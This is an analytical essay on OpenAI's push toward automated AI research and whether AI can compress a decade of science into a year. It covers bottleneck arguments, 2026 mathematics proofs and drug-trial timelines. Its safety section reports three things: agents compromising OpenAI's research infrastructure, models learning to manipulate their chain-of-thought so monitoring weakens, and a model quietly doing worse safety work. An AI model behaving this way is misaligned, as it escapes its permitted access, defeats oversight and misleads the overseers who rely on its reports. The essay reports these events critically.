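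METR's evaluation-design test and the work of Kirgis and colleagues suggest that research judgement may be harder to automate than programming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed to another missing ability, continual learning, which means learning from experience after training ends. A human intern does this by remembering earlier mistakes months later. OpenAI is working on continual learning, which Pachocki called "the thing that we're building" in a March 2026 podcast.

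David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and that bottlenecks and physical limits will slow any process of self-improvement. He cites economists' estimate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a simple model, each doubling of the total research effort spent on AI to date doubles AI's ability *r* times, and AI supplies research effort in proportion to its ability. Each doubling of ability then comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, but takes longer if *r* is below 1, so that self-improvement continues without exploding. Thorstad's evidence is a reason to expect *r* to fall, but it does not settle whether *r* is below 1 today. Chip density, for example, kept doubling for decades because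 research effort grew to match.

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI can also work on the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law treats the part of the work that AI doesn't speed up as fixed, but the researchers Forethought interviewed expected AI to design better experiments, remove subtle bugs and allocate compute more sensibly, all of which would get more out of the same machines. In a small example, several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

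The reply is convincing against anyone who thinks that today's bottlenecks will always limit progress. It is weaker support for a tenfold gain, which would require AI to relieve nearly all of them, including the shortage of good ideas. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop whose participants included people who expect full automation and a rapid acceleration. It also describes the opposing view, that AI in research is an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A 1.7-fold speed-up would already be hard to reconcile with this opposing view, but it is still far short of the tenfold gain needed to do a decade of research in a year.

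### Safety as a brake

OpenAI may also slow the loop down on purpose. In its September report, the company said it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume safety work will keep pace with what its models can do.

OpenAI had already had to halt some training once. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service where it trained them and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

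In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. But researchers moved other projects onto the idle machines, making up for about 85% of the drop. A company can therefore hold back one dangerous model while its research as a whole continues at nearly full speed. To slow the loop of AI doing AI research, it would have to limit what the freed compute is used for.

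On the same day as the report, Pachocki (2026) published a much more worried essay, *An Alien Mind*. He expects the present speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement and thinks that nobody is prepared for the consequences. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before they act. Pachocki reported that this method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general.

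Altman and Pachocki justify building an automated researcher by arguing that alignment is a hard research problem that people will not solve fast enough without AI working alongside them. Pachocki adds that past advances in alignment have been closely tied to advances in AI generally. For instance, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. He also argues that powerful, aligned AI is needed to defend against dangerous AI, and he considers this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn called this circular, because the proposed remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI.

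The argument is not strictly circular, since a well-understood model could help make the next one safe. But that help must be trustworthy and arrive before the danger does, and there are reasons to doubt both. Pachocki concedes that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to score. Much alignment research is hard to score, so automation may speed up the rest of AI research first. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A company that relies on AI for alignment research must be able to notice such failures, but Pachocki says the kind of monitoring it would use is weakening.

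Pachocki concluded that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He called for mandatory safety standards, backed by outside auditors or governments, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime. OpenAI reaffirmed its March 2028 target the same day.

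## From capable AI to faster science

Altman expects the greatest benefits of AI to come from faster research in other fields. In OpenAI's October 2025 livestream, he asked viewers to imagine 200 years of discoveries arriving "in 20 years or in two years", a 10-fold or 100-fold speed-up. In April 2026, in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he talked about a decade of scientific progress in a year, with cures for many diseases and new materials for cheap, safe energy.

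Altman stressed that discoveries build on one another. This makes the progress he describes harder to achieve, because the speed-up depends on how long each result takes as well as on how many results there are. Laboratories can work on separate problems at once, but adding more doesn't help when each discovery has to wait for the one before it. A chain of ten discoveries that each need five years of experiments takes 50 years, however many AI systems are ready to start on the next one.

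### How much faster scientists work already

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "we already hear from scientists that they are two or three times more productive". He cited no measurement. The figure could refer to how fast scientists feel they work, how many papers they publish or how much they discover, and these can differ widely. For example, if writing takes up a tenth of a chemist's project, writing three times faster finishes the project only about 7% sooner.

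OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) describes individual cases of researchers using AI. The mathematician Ernest Ryu spent three evenings guiding ChatGPT to a proof about Nesterov acceleration, a technique for speeding up optimisation. He corrected a calculation error, kept the sound steps and abandoned approaches that failed. The report estimates that ChatGPT made his search 3 to 10 times faster, but nobody solved the same problem without AI for comparison. The physicist Alex Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro an equation that describes how a black hole responds to tides. In about 18 minutes, it found symmetries that had taken him months to find. But he already knew that they existed and were worth finding, and working that out is often the hard part. Both men later joined OpenAI.

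The report also counts about 1.3 million people a week who discuss advanced science and mathematics with ChatGPT, and a 47% rise in their messages during 2025. These figures measure use, not discoveries. In November 2026 OpenAI published a survey of how more than 1,800 scientists use ChatGPT, which its *Science* page lists as covering "reported productivity". Such a survey probably leaves out many scientists who tried ChatGPT and gave up on it. In METR's survey, people reported a smaller gain in the value of their work than in its speed, so scientists who feel two or three times more productive may have increased their discoveries by less than that.

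### Mathematics overtakes the forecasts

OpenAI's forecasts of discoveries are easier to check because they have dates. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". In the October livestream he said it was plausible that AI would make small discoveries in 2026 and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. A week later OpenAI predicted "very small discoveries" for 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

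In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions already in the literature, according to AIChief. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of Erdős's problems, pointed out the mistake, and Weil deleted the post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*.

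In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model did solve a famous Erdős problem. It disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified the result. OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results.

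On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inwards, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the huge terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

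About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

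The strategy also came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, and the agents removed that flaw. This was a great achievement and the last step of a programme that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had started.

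Credit for the result is disputed. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released proofs of several related results with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI had begun its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that turned out to be about the pair. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their work, though he said he did not know and was not accusing anyone.

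OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) explains that this matters beyond one proof because researchers need to know whether they can safely use these tools on unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, they will keep their best ideas away from the most capable models.

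On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves focus very sharply only for brief periods, so the focusing at a typical moment is far weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had not proved in three dimensions until 2025. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the proof depends on a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof on 19 October.

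The cost of such work may be falling quickly. The Navier–Stokes proof took millions of dollars of computation. A month later OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimated very roughly that each cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and reported full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234. If every attempt, failed or successful, cost $1,000, then each full solution cost about $17,000, which is less than a few months of a mathematician's salary. The release was less tidy than the Navier–Stokes proof. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired fourteen.

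The forecasts were therefore much too cautious about mathematics, where the significant discoveries that OpenAI expected from 2028 arrived in 2026. But the forecasts were about discoveries in general, and Gary Marcus doubts how far the results in mathematics extend to other fields. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he argues that OpenAI disclosed too little about its methods for anyone to tell whether they work in fields where a computer can't verify the answer.

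### Why experiments take longer than proofs

The proof assistant Lean removes most of the work of judging a proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, but the computer checks the argument itself. An AI system can therefore try thousands of arguments and discard the wrong ones without any physical experiments. But no program can certify that a new drug is safe, because people have to take the drug and doctors have to observe its effects over time.

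Physics falls between the two. In October OpenAI also announced a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that the Nobel laureate David Gross leads the outside experts on this result. Such a proof establishes that a theory is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that nature follows the theory. A theory that makes new predictions may need a new detector before anyone can test it.

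OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences shows where AI can help in a laboratory. Retro wanted better versions of four proteins that can turn adult cells back into something like stem cells. This reprogramming is slow and inefficient. OpenAI built a protein-engineering model, GPT-4b micro, which generated thousands of candidate proteins. The researchers narrowed these to a few hundred, made DNA for them, and used viruses to carry it into human connective-tissue cells. After 10 to 14 days, they ranked the candidates by markers of successful reprogramming.

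OpenAI reported that for some of the proteins, about half of the model's variants did better than the natural version. The best variants matched and sometimes beat the leading human-engineered ones. OpenAI says such work shortens trial and error from years to months. That is plausible, but its report gives no success rate for human designers working on the same task with the same budget. The results also come from cells in a dish, so they don't establish that the proteins would make a good treatment.

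The waiting time matters as much as the success rate. In this case, AI made each round more productive but did not make the cells grow faster. If every round takes 14 days, a laboratory can run at most 26 consecutive rounds a year, even if the model designs proteins instantly.

Drug development has much longer waits. According to OpenAI's report, it takes an average of 10 to 15 years to go from finding a drug target (the molecule in the body the drug acts on) to approval in the United States. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with 4 for discovery and laboratory and animal tests and 8 for human trials and official review.

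| What changes | Early work | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| AI finishes the early work instantly | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Trials and review also take half as long | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 3 |
| What a tenfold speed-up would require | 0 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 10 |

The bottleneck formula from AI research also applies to drug development, but with less favourable numbers. Even with perfect AI in the early stages, drug development would fall far short of a decade's progress in a year.

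### Ways around the slow steps

Better choice of experiments is the reply with the most evidence, because the Retro work is an example of it. It could matter even more in trials, where failures are expensive. If one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, and AI could raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs. Each drug would still take as long to reach patients, so a series of discoveries that each depend on the last would not go faster.

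Simulation can replace some experiments. OpenAI's report describes neural networks that approximate slow physical simulations, and others that learn the energy rules of molecules. Simulation works best where scientists already know the underlying equations. Nobody has comparable equations for a whole patient, and a model trained on past patients may be least reliable for a drug that works in a new way.

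Automated laboratories could operate day and night and run many more experiments at once. They would save the time people spend handling samples, though Retro's cells would still need 10 to 14 days. AI agents also have to interpret the machines' results. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks that test how well agents interpret raw data and handle everyday laboratory science, according to OpenAI's *Research* page. By then OpenAI was also testing its models' mathematical ability on Millennium Prize Problems.

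Regulators could shorten trials and reviews by accepting earlier signs that a drug works, such as a change in the blood instead of longer survival. That saves years if the early sign reliably predicts the later outcome, but harms patients if it doesn't. Some waiting would remain under any rules, because nobody can learn in six months whether a treatment prevents relapse for five years. In its January 2026 report, OpenAI asked the American government for AI training, open data, infrastructure and wider access to models, but proposed no change to drug trials. Its foundation has promised $25 billion for curing disease and protecting society against AI's risks, and some of this could pay for new biological data.

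Moving money to the slow steps would also help, but economists' weak-link models suggest a limit to the gain. In these models, research needs several inputs that cannot replace one another, so the scarcest one limits output. Suppose half of a science budget goes to analysis and half to experiments, and AI makes analysis 100 times more productive. If the budget is split as before, output doesn't rise, because the number of experiments hasn't changed. If nearly all the money moves to experiments, the number of experiments can almost double, and so can output. Output can rise further only if experiments get cheaper. The mathematical results of 2026 don't count against this argument, because mathematics has no experiments to pay for.

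### Good questions and real understanding

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, has argued that good questions are scarcer than good answers, and that a model trained to answer well may never ask a question nobody else has thought of. According to Anthropic (2026), the mathematicians who created First Proof, a test made from unpublished research problems, similarly think that most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

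The successes of 2026 do not refute this. People posed the unit-distance problem in 1946 and local smoothing in 1991, and mathematics has thousands of other well-defined problems for a machine to try. For example, mathematicians search for *elliptic curves*, a kind of equation that cryptographers use, with a high rank. A curve's rank is the number of independent families of solutions in fractions that it has. With AI's help, searchers have raised the record from 29 in 2024 to 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves come from a technique that Noam Elkies invented in 2006, and that nobody, human or machine, seems to have the new idea needed to settle whether the rank has a limit.

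AI has shown some originality, though. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the key formula in a physics paper before another OpenAI model proved it, according to the paper as quoted in leanprover-community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026). The auxiliary equation behind local smoothing was also new. These cases count against the view that AI can only answer the exact question it is given. They are still far from inventing a field, as Newton did with calculus. OpenAI said in its January report that the models of the time could not do that. The objection may also matter less in medicine, where people already know many of the questions they want answered, such as which drug will stop a given cancer, and the slow part is finding the answers.

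Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection, that scientists can produce more papers without understanding more. The events of 2026 strengthen their case. Buckmaster called one of his own AI-assisted papers "AI slop" and apologised for it. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter accusing AI companies of putting speed ahead of verifying results, giving credit and passing on understanding. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some experts called the way OpenAI presented its August results research misconduct.

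In *Community and Company*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts argues that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an account of which steps are new and which are known. She adds that a company releasing hundreds of proofs without such accounts discourages others from writing them, because they can no longer publish the results as their own.

OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. One of the results disproved the *exponential time hypothesis*, which says that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true must grow exponentially with the number of its variables. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard.

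The models disproved the hypothesis on 16 October, and OpenAI had a Lean proof a day later. 张 reports that finding faster algorithms that people can use will take much more research. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose the hypothesis, agreed to join Ryan Williams of MIT in leading the effort to explain the result. The three wrote that other people must be able to reconstruct, question and build on the result.
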